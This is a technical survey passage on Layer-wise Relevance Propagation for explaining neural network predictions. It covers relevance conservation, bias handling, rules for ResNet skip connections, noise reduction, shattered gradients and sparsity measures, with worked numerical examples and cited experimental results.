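Keeping the biases separate can leave very little relevance for the inputs. Gibaru and Nyiri tested VGG-16 on 200 photographs and found that, under LRP-0, the biases received on average 92% of the class score. Half of the pixel scores were negative, and they mostly cancelled out the positive ones. The heatmap shows only these pixel scores, which add up to a small fraction of the output they are supposed to explain.

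Dividing the biases' relevance among the inputs solves this problem but can give inputs relevance for output that comes from the biases. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + 5$ and the input is $x_1 = 1$. The output is 6, so $x_1$ gets a score of 6, even though removing it lowers the output by only 1.

This example also shows how LRP differs from some other methods whose scores must add up to a set total. Sarpong and Commey define completeness as the property that scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is a reference input such as a black image. Integrated gradients has this property. LRP instead distributes $f(x)$, which is the same total only if $f(x') = 0$. In the example, the output at zero is 5, so a complete attribution with zero as the reference gives $x_1$ a score of 1.

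### A rule can conserve relevance and ignore the model

The flat rule shows that conservation is not sufficient for faithfulness. It conserves relevance exactly because it divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, but these shares don't depend on the weights or the activations. For example, the output of a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2)$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, yet the flat rule gives $x_2$ half of the relevance.

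In a fully connected network, using the flat rule at every layer gives each of the $n$ inputs the same score, $f(x)/n$, whether the weights are trained or random. This attribution passes any conservation check but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between inputs.

LRP-0 is a better test case than the flat rule, which nobody proposes to use throughout a network and which lacks the other two properties on Samek and colleagues' list. LRP-0 conserves relevance, gives signed scores, and depends on both the weights and the input. Gibaru and Nyiri compared it with several other rules on VGG-16, counting the biases as inputs so that all the rules conserved the output to about one part in a million. They divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blurred the patches in order of relevance, and calculated the area between the two removal curves (ABPC).

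| Rule | Share of output on biases | Negative share of pixel relevance | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 |
| Positive-only | 16% | 0% | 0.431 |
| Alpha-beta, repaired ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) | 32% | 20% | 0.431 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0% | 0.419 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 |
| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 40% | 2% | 0.427 |
| Random scores | – | – | −0.001 |

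The last three rules are their own proposals. The activity-weighted rule gives positive contributions a larger share of the relevance the more active a neuron is. The Sinkhorn rules search for the conserving flow of relevance through the whole network that is closest to a reference flow, instead of dividing relevance one neuron at a time.

Conservation doesn't explain any of the differences in the last column, since all these rules conserve relevance. The share that goes to the biases doesn't explain them well either. The basic Sinkhorn rule leaves the least relevance on the biases but does worse than the version that leaves 40% there. LRP-0's result is partly due to the test, which adds up the scores within each patch. LRP-0's positive and negative scores alternate from pixel to pixel, so they largely cancel. Even so, a rule with all three of the listed properties can rank patches hardly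 better than chance.

### Conservation can rule out agreement with leave-one-out effects

Conservation can also actively prevent an attribution from matching the effects of removing features. Two small functions show how. Both have an output of 1 at the input $(1, 1)$:

$$f_{\mathrm{and}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad f_{\mathrm{or}} = x_1 + x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the first function outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and the second outputs 1 when at least one of them is.

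For $f_{\mathrm{and}}$, setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both leave-one-out effects are 1. Each input contributes 1 to the neuron's sum and the bias contributes −1, for a total of 1, so LRP-0 gives each input a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1. The input scores match the leave-one-out effects, but they add up to 2 instead of the output of 1. Dividing the bias's −1 equally between the inputs lowers each input's score to 1/2, so the input scores add up to 1.

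For $f_{\mathrm{or}}$, setting one input to zero leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. LRP-0 first gives each input 1 through its direct connection to the output, and gives the hidden ReLU neuron −1. The hidden neuron then passes −1 to each input and +1 to its bias. Each input ends up with $1 - 1 = 0$, which again matches the leave-one-out effects, and the bias receives the whole output. Dividing the bias's relevance between the inputs again gives 1/2 each.

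| | $f_{\mathrm{and}}$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Bias | $f_{\mathrm{or}}$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1, 1 | – | 0, 0 | – |
| LRP-0, bias kept separate | 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Bias divided among inputs | 1/2, 1/2 | – | 1/2, 1/2 | – |

The leave-one-out effects of the two inputs add up to 2 for one function and 0 for the other, while the output is 1 for both. Any rule whose scores add up to the output must therefore get at least one effect wrong for each function. Here, conservation also gives both functions the same scores, although they respond to removal in opposite ways.

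With the biases kept separate, LRP-0 matches leave-one-out effects here because removing one input never pushes the hidden neuron's sum below zero. The match does not hold in general. At the input $(0.8, 0.8)$, LRP-0 gives each input of $f_{\mathrm{and}}$ a score of 0.8, but removing one lowers the output by only 0.6.

### Fair shares and removal effects

A defender of conservation can reply that 1/2 each is the right answer if relevance describes how the inputs share the output, rather than how the output responds to perturbations. Both functions output 1 and treat their two inputs identically, so an equal split seems the only fair one. Gibaru and Nyiri draw the same distinction and leave the response to perturbations to gradients.

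Game theory supports this reply. The Shapley value adds the features one at a time, starting from a reference input, and records how much each one changes the output. It then averages over all possible orders. For $f_{\mathrm{and}}$, with zero as the reference, the first input to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1. For $f_{\mathrm{or}}$, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. The average is 1/2 per input in both cases. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies four conditions:

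1. The shares add up to the total.
2. Interchangeable features get equal shares.
3. A feature that never changes anything gets zero.
4. If one adds two games together, the shares add up too.

The shares also correctly predict the effect of setting both inputs to zero, which lowers the output of either function by 1, the sum of the two halves. LRP-0's input scores predict a drop of 2 for $f_{\mathrm{and}}$ and no drop for $f_{\mathrm{or}}$. Under the definition by Madsen and colleagues, the conserving scores agree exactly with the effect of removing both inputs, but agree with the effects of single removals only if one tolerates an error of 1/2. LRP-0's scores match the single removals exactly but not the removal of both inputs. For $f_{\mathrm{or}}$, the conserving scores are misleading about whether deleting one word would change a decision, but they show which words the decision rests on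 better than LRP-0's two zeros do.

Conservation alone doesn't make the shares fair. It is only the first of Shapley's four conditions, and the flat rule breaks the third. The common rules don't generally give Shapley values either. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(10, 9)$, adding $x_1$ first changes the output by 10, and then adding $x_2$ changes it by −9. In the other order, $x_2$ changes it by 0 and $x_1$ by 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 5.5 for $x_1$ and −4.5 for $x_2$. LRP-0 gives 10 and −9, and the positive-only rule gives 1 and 0. All three attributions add up to 1, so defending a rule as a fair division takes more than showing that it conserves relevance.

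### Conservation in ResNets

In a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, the layers are grouped into blocks. Each block adds its result to a copy of its input, which arrives through a skip connection. To conserve relevance, the backward pass must divide the relevance reaching this addition between the two branches. If both branches received the full amount, the total would double at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the total relevance at the inputs would be 65,536 times the output.

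Otsuki and colleagues proposed two ways to divide relevance at the addition. One gives half to each branch. The other divides it in proportion to the sizes of the two values being added:

$$R_{\mathrm{skip}} = \frac{|h_{\mathrm{skip}}|}{|h_{\mathrm{skip}}| + |h_{\mathrm{block}}|}\, R, \qquad R_{\mathrm{block}} = \frac{|h_{\mathrm{block}}|}{|h_{\mathrm{skip}}| + |h_{\mathrm{block}}|}\, R$$

Both conserve relevance. The second splits it by size, which Bach and colleagues considered unrealistic, and can credit a block for an output that the block reduced.

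They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 photographs of birds. Their main measure, the insertion-deletion score, inserts pixels into a blank image from most to least relevant, then deletes pixels from the full image in the same order. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Inserting the most relevant pixels first produces the same pictures as deleting the least relevant first, so the score is the area between two removal curves, one for deleting the least relevant pixels first and one for deleting the most relevant first.

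The results on ImageNet, in percent, include further comparisons from the paper's supplement, cited here as Otsuki (2024):

| Method | Insertion-deletion score |
|---|---|
| Earlier LRP, epsilon rule | 1.1 |
| Earlier LRP, mixed rules | 1.1 |
| Split by size, positive-only rule | 54.5 |
| Split by size, mixed rules | 64.4 |
| Equal split, positive-only rule | 51.7 |
| Either split, nothing through unchanged skip connections | 51.0 |
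| Grad-CAM | 37.1 |

On the bird photographs, the new method scored 58.2, compared with 1.1 for earlier LRP and 45.7 for Grad-CAM, the best competing method. Grad-CAM highlights regions using only the last convolutional layer.

Conservation may not account for all of the increase from 1.1 to 54.5, because several things changed at once. Most obviously, the baseline used the epsilon rule and the new method used the positive-only rule. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the increase, because when both methods used the epsilon rule in the upper blocks and the positive-only rule below, as reported in the supplement, the baseline stayed at 1.1 and the new method rose to 64.4.

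The new method also rounds the pixel scores to eight levels before the test. In a separate comparison, this step alone raised the score from 37.6 to 51.0. Without it, that version of the method was about as good as Grad-CAM. The rounding is unrelated to conservation and in general changes the total relevance. Otsuki and colleagues confirmed on 100 images that the relevance added up to the predicted probability at three points in the network, but they scored the rounded maps.

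The remaining rows of the table also show little benefit from conservation. All the splits conserve relevance, including those that send none through the unchanged skip connections, yet their scores range from 51.0 to 54.5. The best result came from the mixture that includes the epsilon rule, which absorbs some relevance by design. Conservation also didn't prevent individual failures. Otsuki reports that 311 of the 1,000 explanations scored no higher than Grad-CAM's average. Among the 100 worst, 40 highlighted too small an area, 25 too large an area, and 35 the wrong pixels.

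The experiment shows that LRP depends heavily on having a sensible rule for skip connections, but it doesn't show that conservation is the reason. Showing that would require comparing two versions that differ only in whether they conserve relevance at the additions.

### Later tests

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) gave up strict conservation in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, including for ResNet-50. Their rule divides by a neuron's number of inputs rather than by its sum, which can be close to zero. For the example neuron this gives 5 and −4.5, in the same proportion as LRP-0 but with a total of 0.5. Neurons with larger sums pass on more relevance than neurons with smaller ones, and this uneven scaling can change which pixels rank highest.

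Gibaru and Nyiri's later work on ConvNeXt-Tiny comes closer to isolating the effect of conservation. This network also has skip connections, and its hidden values can be negative. If both values entering an addition are negative, the positive-only rule loses the relevance because there is no positive contribution to receive it. In the median image, 45% of the output was lost this way. Gibaru and Nyiri repaired the rule by letting negative contributions receive relevance when there are no positive ones. The repaired rule, LRP-0 and their activity-weighted rule all conserve the output, but the first two had an ABPC of 0.216 and the activity-weighted rule reached 0.249.

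The result most favourable to conservation comes from comparing LRP-0 with gradient times input on ConvNeXt, where LRP-0 scored 0.216 and gradient times input scored 0.063. The two methods differ on this network because it uses a smooth activation function and normalisation layers, for which gradient times input can fail to conserve the total relevance. The changes that restore conservation improved the ranking of patches, but they also replace the local slope of each activation function with an average slope, which could help for reasons unrelated to conservation.

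Researchers can use conservation to describe LRP without using it to choose the rules. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which explains models trained on gene activity in cells, presents conservation as the principle that LRP typically follows. However, it chooses a combination of rules for each of its three models by masking the genes with the highest relevance and keeping the combination that scores best.

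## Noise reduction

An LRP-0 heatmap of a photograph often looks like television static, with positive and negative scores mixed from pixel to pixel. Reducing this noise is a common reason for choosing a different rule in image networks. But people use the word "noise" for three different problems, and a rule that helps with one may not help with the others:

- Large positive and negative scores nearly cancel, so they add up to a small output.
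- The gradient changes sharply between nearly identical inputs, and so do attributions that depend on it. Researchers call such gradients shattered.
- The data varies in ways unrelated to the task, and the model learns to subtract this variation.

### Scores that nearly cancel

LRP-0 gives the inputs of the example neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(10, 9)$, scores whose absolute values add up to 19 times its output. More generally, let $P$ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the size of its negative ones. If the neuron has no bias, LRP-0 multiplies the absolute total of the relevance by

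$$\frac{P + N}{P - N}$$

which has no upper limit, because $P - N$ can be arbitrarily close to zero.

This growth can compound from layer to layer. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are themselves the outputs of neurons in a lower layer:

$$x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2), \quad x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 - u_3), \qquad u_1 = 100,\ u_2 = 90,\ u_3 = 81.$$

The first neuron passes 100 to $u_1$ and −90 to $u_2$. The second passes another −90 to $u_2$ and 81 to $u_3$. The scores are now 100, −180 and 81. They still add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 361, which is 19 squared. Scores in real networks usually grow more slowly, because few neurons are so finely balanced and some of the shares that reach a neuron from above cancel each other.

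These large scores are correct for small changes. If $u_2$ rises by 0.5%, LRP-0 predicts that the output will fall by 0.9, and it does. But if $u_2$ rises by 1%, LRP-0 predicts a fall of 1.8, while the output falls by only 1, to zero.

### What the other rules do to the example

The gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ raises the positive weight of the example neuron from 1 to 1.25. The contributions become 12.5 and −9, which sum to 3.5, so the scores are $12.5/3.5 \approx 3.57$ and $-9/3.5 \approx -2.57$. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ gives scores of 2 and −1, and the positive-only rule gives 1 and 0.

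These rules also limit how fast scores can grow. An active neuron without a bias has $N < P$, so the gamma rule multiplies the absolute total by less than $1 + 2/\gamma$, which is 9 for $\gamma = 0.25$. The alpha-beta rule multiplies it by 3 at any neuron with both positive and negative contributions, however close they come to cancelling. The positive-only rule doesn't increase it.

The table compares the scores with the leave-one-out effects. Its last two columns give the infidelity, which is the average squared gap between predicted and observed changes. The first of these columns is for setting each input to zero, and the second is for lowering each input by 5%.

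| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Infidelity, full removals | Infidelity, 5% reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | −9 | – | – |
| LRP-0 | 10 | −9 | 40.5 | 0 |
| Gamma 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 20.3 | 0.05 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 3.57 | −2.57 | 24.0 | 0.10 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2 | −1 | 32.5 | 0.16 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.20 |

Under every rule, the scores add up to 1, while the leave-one-out effects add up to −8. The scores therefore exceed the effects by a total of 9, and a rule can only move this error from one input to the other. LRP-0 puts all of the error on $x_1$. The positive-only rule corrects the score of $x_1$ but sets the score of $x_2$ to 0, so its error is just as large.

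A mild gamma rule does better than both on full removals because it divides the error between the inputs. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the division happens to be equal, which gives the lowest infidelity possible for scores that add up to 1. These scores are also the Shapley values from the previous section, though other inputs would require a different gamma. On 5% reductions, every step away from LRP-0 makes the predictions worse.

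The epsilon rule reduces noise differently. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it gives 5 and −4.5, in the same ratio as LRP-0 but with half the total. As Nyiri and Gibaru explain, $\varepsilon$ absorbs relevance when a neuron's contributions are weak or contradictory. Such neurons therefore contribute less to the heatmap, but each neuron still divides its relevance in the same proportions.

Erasing negative contributions can be a practical problem. *ECQx* (2021), a paper on compressing networks using LRP, notes that with $\beta = 0$ the parts of a network that contribute only negatively may get no relevance. It therefore uses $\beta = 1$ for convolutional layers.

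### Shattered gradients

Scores can be inflated even when the gradient is not shattered. The example neuron's derivatives are 1 and −1 wherever $x_1 > x_2$, so its gradient is constant in that region. Shattering appears when many neurons switch on and off at different points.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* with networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

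They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the neuron in question and the output. The gradient is a sum over all paths through these layers, and a path only counts if every neuron on it is active. A typical input activates half of the neurons in each layer, which leaves a fraction $1/2^L$ of the paths. Only a quarter of all the neurons in each layer are active for both of two typical inputs, so a fraction $1/4^L$ of the paths count for both. The share of one gradient's paths that also count for the other is therefore

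$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

With ten layers, this correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections make it much higher. For a ResNet with 100 layers and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each block's result by 0.1 before adding it to the block's input.

The proof covers networks with random weights, so it can't show how badly shattered the gradients of a trained classifier are. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. In their review, Samek and colleagues ran a trained network, VGG-16, on consecutive frames of a video in which an athlete lifts a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score itself. LRP-0 inherits such jumps because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network.

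The gamma rule makes the jumps smaller. Suppose $x_2$ rises from 9 to 9.9 in the example neuron, so that the output falls to 0.1. LRP-0 gives scores of 10 and −9.9, which both drop suddenly to zero when $x_2$ reaches 10 and the neuron switches off. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the scores at $x_2 = 9.9$ are only about 0.48 and −0.38, and they shrink to zero together with the output. LRP-0 multiplies each contribution by the ratio $a_k/z_k$, which is either 1 or 0. The gamma rule divides $a_k$ by an enlarged sum that is still positive when the neuron switches off, so its ratio falls gradually. The alpha-beta and positive-only rules also remove the jump. At $x_2 = 9.9$, the alpha-beta rule gives scores of 0.2 and −0.1, and the positive-only rule gives 0.1 and 0.

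### A signal and a disturbance

The remaining kind of noise is in the data. Suppose the example neuron receives the sound levels from two microphones. The first picks up a voice at level 1 and traffic at level 9, so $x_1 = 10$. The second picks up only the traffic, so $x_2 = 9$. The neuron subtracts the second from the first and recovers the voice.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use the same arithmetic, without the ReLU, to argue that LRP fails even on a linear model. They divide the input into a signal $s$, which carries the information the model is after, and a disturbance $d$, which they call the distractor. In their view, a correct attribution multiplies each weight by the signal alone. LRP-0 multiplies it by the whole input:

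$$\underbrace{(10,\,-9)}_{\text{LRP-0}} = \underbrace{(1,\,0)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{(9,\,-9)}_{\text{disturbance}}$$

In the forward pass, the neuron adds 9 and −9, so the disturbance cancels out. In the backward pass, the two numbers go to different inputs, so both stay in the heatmap. If the traffic rose to level 90, the output would still be 1, but LRP-0 would give scores of 91 and −90.

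The model's weights don't show where the signal is, because the model has to choose them so that the disturbance cancels. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the signal from data. For a neuron with the sum $y$, their simplest estimate of the signal's direction is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}[y]}$$

which measures how much each input changes as $y$ changes. If the voice and the traffic vary independently, the first microphone's level rises one for one with $y$ and the second's is unrelated to it, so $a = (1, 0)$. PatternAttribution, their alternative to the standard LRP rules, multiplies these numbers by the weights and passes relevance back with the result. Here it gives scores of 1 and 0. A companion method, PatternNet, displays the estimated signal itself as an image.

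The positive-only rule also gives 1 and 0, but only because the disturbance enters $x_2$ with a negative weight. Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently and by equal amounts. The output then rises with $x_1$ and falls with $x_2$ to the same degree, so $a = (0.5, -0.5)$. PatternAttribution with this estimate gives each input a score of 0.5, while the positive-only rule still gives 1 and 0. Dropping negative contributions is therefore not a general way to isolate a signal.

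Kindermans and colleagues tested their estimates on VGG-16 by replacing patches of photographs with their average colour, starting with the most relevant patch. The class probability fell fastest, by a large margin, when they ranked the patches with a version that estimates the signal separately for inputs that activate a neuron and inputs that don't. The simple estimate above did worse than LRP-0, although it solves the microphone example and captures much more of the information in a neuron's input than the weights do. So finding the signal at individual neurons didn't guarantee a better ranking of patches. They didn't test the gamma and alpha-beta rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning the signal is better than the usual ways of reducing noise.

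### The signal or everything the model uses

PatternAttribution can give different scores to the same function at the same input, depending on the data. This is a problem if faithfulness means predicting how the model responds to changes, because the same function responds the same way whatever data it was trained on. An earlier paper, *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016), acknowledges the case for LRP-0 by proving in its appendix that LRP-0 is a valid decomposition of the function a ReLU network computes. But it objects that using this decomposition as an explanation assumes that the data contains no disturbance.

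They illustrated the objection by adding increasing amounts of random noise to images of handwritten digits. LRP-0 heatmaps were crisp on clean images but got worse as the noise increased, while the gradient stayed fairly stable. Part of the crispness came from the black background, whose pixels have a value of zero and so get a score of zero. Adding noise gives these pixels nonzero scores. They also said that higher layers contain less noise, so LRP-0 is safer to use there, which agrees with the usual advice to reserve it for the top of the network.

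The two attributions in the microphone example measure different things. If the second microphone fails and reports zero, the output jumps from 1 to 10, so the model depends on it. Only LRP-0 shows this dependence, by giving the second microphone a score of −9. To locate the voice, one can instead replace each input with the value it would have without the voice. The first input falls from 10 to 9, which lowers the output by 1, and the second stays at 9, which changes nothing. These effects match the other attribution's scores of 1 and 0.

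The disagreement is about whether to replace a removed input with zero or with a value that contains the disturbance but not the signal. A score of zero for $x_2$ is correct if the question is about the voice, but misleading about what would happen if the microphone broke. The deep Taylor framework, covered in a later section, treats the choice of replacement as the choice of a root point.

### Pixels, groups and smoother functions

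The defence of noise reduction in image networks rests on the practical point from Samek and colleagues that relevance should go to groups of pixels when single-pixel effects are hard to isolate. This defence doesn't require knowing which part of the data is signal. If the example neuron detects an edge between two neighbouring pixels, removing both lowers the output by 1. Every rule in the table gives the pair a total of 1, so the rules differ only in how they divide it between the two pixels. Someone who only wants to know whether the edge matters can ignore that division.

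Adding up LRP-0 scores within each group does not solve the whole problem. Gibaru and Nyiri did this for image patches in a test on VGG-16, and LRP-0 still ranked the patches hardly better than chance, far behind the positive-only rule. The total left after scores cancel within a patch is evidently a poor guide to the patch's importance, so one has to reduce noise during the backward pass rather than afterwards.

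Other arguments for smoothing concern the reader instead of the model. Nyiri and Gibaru justify the gamma rule in lower layers by saying that these layers are close to the heatmap people will look at, which should be smooth. In their review, Samek and colleagues measure how easy a heatmap is to interpret by the size of its compressed image file. For VGG-16, this was 1,828 bytes with LRP and 5,795 with integrated gradients. A heatmap with a smaller file may be easier to read, but file size does not measure faithfulness.

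The opposing view is that the static is real. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. On this view, a method that produces a smooth heatmap explains a smoother function $\tilde f$ in place of the network $f$. They define the resulting "explanation gap" as

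$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\big\|^2\, dx.$$

Evidence that the network's own structure causes some of the static comes from training otherwise identical networks with the ReLU and with a smoothed version of it. In one comparison, smoothing the ReLU roughly halved the average spatial frequency of the gradient, a measure of how finely its values vary across the image. The gradients were cleaner even though the explanation method stayed the same.

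Usually nobody can write down the smoother function, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the difference in average frequency between a method's heatmap and the plain gradient. On their ReLU network the gap was 0.104 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, but only 0.005 for LRP. This is only weak evidence that LRP rules in general are faithful. The LRP heatmap had almost the same average frequency as the gradient, 0.394 against 0.390, so the test doesn't cover rules that smooth strongly. Two heatmaps with the same average frequency can also highlight different pixels. More fundamentally, the definition gives the plain gradient a gap of zero, so using it means assuming that the gradient is the right explanation.

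The gradient is the best predictor of the model's response only for very small changes to the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proves this and shows that smoothing can improve predictions for larger changes. The theorem on smoothing requires that the attribution fluctuate much more between nearby inputs than the model's response to the changes does, and that the attribution's errors at those inputs largely cancel when averaged. In the paper's experiments, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 on handwritten digits. When scores were multiplied by the input, it lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 on small colour photographs and only from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet.

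Smoothing can go too far. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that only trying to make an attribution less sensitive to changes in the input produces a constant that explains nothing. Cleaner heatmaps also don't necessarily help people. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to infer from heatmaps which of the two a model used. SmoothGrad lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised the participants' accuracy only from 47% to 50%. With an attribution that minimised infidelity directly, accuracy was 88%.

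SmoothGrad's success doesn't automatically carry over to LRP, because SmoothGrad averages true gradients, including their negative values, whereas the gamma rule changes the weights to favour positive ones. The example neuron does show the same pattern, however. A mild gamma rule predicts the effects of full removals better than LRP-0 does, but the effects of small changes worse. A smoother function can therefore predict the original network's response to large changes better than the network's own gradient does.

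### Evidence that would settle the question

One could test both views on the original network by making larger and larger changes to the pixels on which LRP-0 and the gamma rule disagree most. If LRP-0's predictions stay accurate for changes as large as those between ordinary photographs, the static reflects something the network uses, and smoothing hides it. If LRP-0's predictions fail after tiny changes while the gamma rule's hold up, smoothing is justified for the larger changes. Repeating the test with groups of pixels would check the defenders' more specific claim, which implies that the gamma rule's advantage is greatest for groups.

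The existing results are mixed. Samek and colleagues found that removing a few scattered pixels chosen by integrated gradients could eliminate most of a class score, which suggests that networks depend on fine detail. In Gibaru and Nyiri's patch test, however, the rules that reduce noise did better. Both experiments used only the order of the attribution scores, so neither tested whether the size of a score predicts the effect of changing the input.

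The smoothed networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues would allow a more direct test of the claim that noise reduction explains the wrong function. One could train a ReLU network and a smoothed one on the same data, apply the gamma rule to the ReLU network, and make the same changes to the inputs of both. If the gamma rule's scores predict the smoothed network's responses better than they predict the ReLU network's, the claim is right.

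## Sparsity

An attribution is sparse if a few features hold most of the relevance. Sparsity is different from low noise, although the two are easy to confuse because both make a heatmap easier to read. For example, the flat rule produces a uniform heatmap in a fully connected network, which is free of noise but not sparse.

### Measuring sparsity

One could simply count the scores that equal zero, but this treats a tiny score the same as a large one. A common alternative is the Gini index, which also measures inequality of wealth. It uses the absolute values of the scores, sorted from smallest to largest:

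$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{|R|_{(k)}}{\sum_i |R_i|}\cdot\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $|R|_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute score. Take four features with scores of 6, 3, −1 and 0. The sorted absolute values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, which make up 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 of the total. The second fraction in the formula is 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so

$$G = 1 - 2\,(0 + 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.075) = 0.5.$$

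Four equal scores would give 0, while a single nonzero score among the four would give 0.75, the maximum for four features. For $n$ features the maximum is $1 - 1/n$, which is practically 1 for an image.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Under these criteria, moving some relevance from a large score to a small one should lower sparsity, multiplying every score by the same number should leave it unchanged, and adding a feature with a score of zero should raise it. A black border around a photograph can therefore make an LRP-0 heatmap sparser, so it is safest to compare Gini indices only on the same data.

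The Gini index does not depend on which feature has which score. If we shuffle the four scores above at random, the index is still 0.5, although the attribution may now be wrong. A high Gini index is therefore not evidence that an attribution is faithful.

### Why people want sparse attributions

Sparse explanations are useful mainly because people can only take in a few features at a time. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a loan decision, where the customer, the regulator and the model's developers all want a short list of reasons. With photographs, a reader can often see which parts of a heatmap belong to an object and ignore the rest. This is much harder with a long DNA sequence.

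A short list can leave out most of the explanation. Suppose a loan model's score is the sum of two contributions of 2 and a hundred contributions of 0.05. The strong contributions total 4 and the weak ones total 5, so a list of only the strong ones leaves out 5 of the 9 points.

The other common reason for removing weak scores is that they may be artefacts. This is a good reason if the explanation method produced the artefacts. Chalasani and colleagues, however, attribute weak scores to artefacts in the training data or the training process, and they call a feature weak if it has little correlation with the correct answer. A model can still rely on such a feature. If it does, the score accurately describes a badly trained model, and removing it makes the attribution less faithful.

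Sometimes there is reason to expect the correct attribution to be sparse. *GANMEX* (2020) explains why a classifier chose one class over another, similar one, so only the features that distinguish the two should score highly. Even there, sparsity could mislead. Integrated gradients with a reference input of zero did about as well as the other top methods on the Gini index, which measures sparsity, but the paper suggests that it did so by "incorrectly hiding some key features". With this reference, the method gives any zero-valued pixel a score of zero, even if the model relies on that pixel being dark.

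### Sparse explanations and sparse models

An explanation can be sparse even when the model uses many features. For example, a model that outputs the largest of 100 inputs can depend on any of them, but LRP gives all the relevance to whichever is largest. Conversely, the flat rule spreads relevance even to inputs that don't affect the model's output.

Chalasani and colleagues tested whether sparser weights lead to sparser attributions. They compared ordinary training with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, and with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the model. The table shows how much each alternative raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients.

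| Data | Model | L1 regularisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom records | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spam emails | Logistic regression | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Handwritten digits | Deep network | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Small colour photographs | Deep network | 0.022 | 0.081 |

In logistic regression, a feature with a weight of zero gets a score of zero, so sparse weights lead directly to sparse attributions. In the deep networks, L1 regularisation had much less effect than adversarial training did, so sparse attributions there don't necessarily come from sparse weights.

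*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) also trains for sparse attributions directly, by rewarding a high Gini index. All these methods change the model, so a sparser attribution can be a faithful description of the new model. A propagation rule changes only the description. The same distinction matters for sparse feature circuits, which describe a language model's behavior using a small set of internal features.

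### How the epsilon rule makes an attribution sparser

If a neuron's contributions add up to a positive number $z$, the epsilon rule passes on the fraction

$$\frac{z}{z + \varepsilon}$$

of its relevance and absorbs the rest. A neuron with $z = \varepsilon$ passes on half. If $z$ is ten times as large as $\varepsilon$ it passes on 91%, and if $z$ is a tenth of $\varepsilon$ it passes on 9%. The rule therefore works as a soft filter that removes most of the relevance of neurons with a small net input.

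Suppose the output is the sum of two ReLU neurons without biases. Neuron A has contributions of 6 and 4, so its activation and relevance are both 10. Neuron B has contributions of 5.1 and −5, so its activation and relevance are both 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, A passes on $10/10.5$, or about 95%, of its relevance, and B passes on $0.1/0.6$, or about 17%.

| | Leave-one-out effect | LRP-0 | Epsilon rule |
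|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 6 | 6 | 5.71 |
| A, second input | 4 | 4 | 3.81 |
| B, first input | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.85 |
| B, second input | −5 | −5 | −0.83 |
| Sum | 5.1 | 10.1 | 9.54 |
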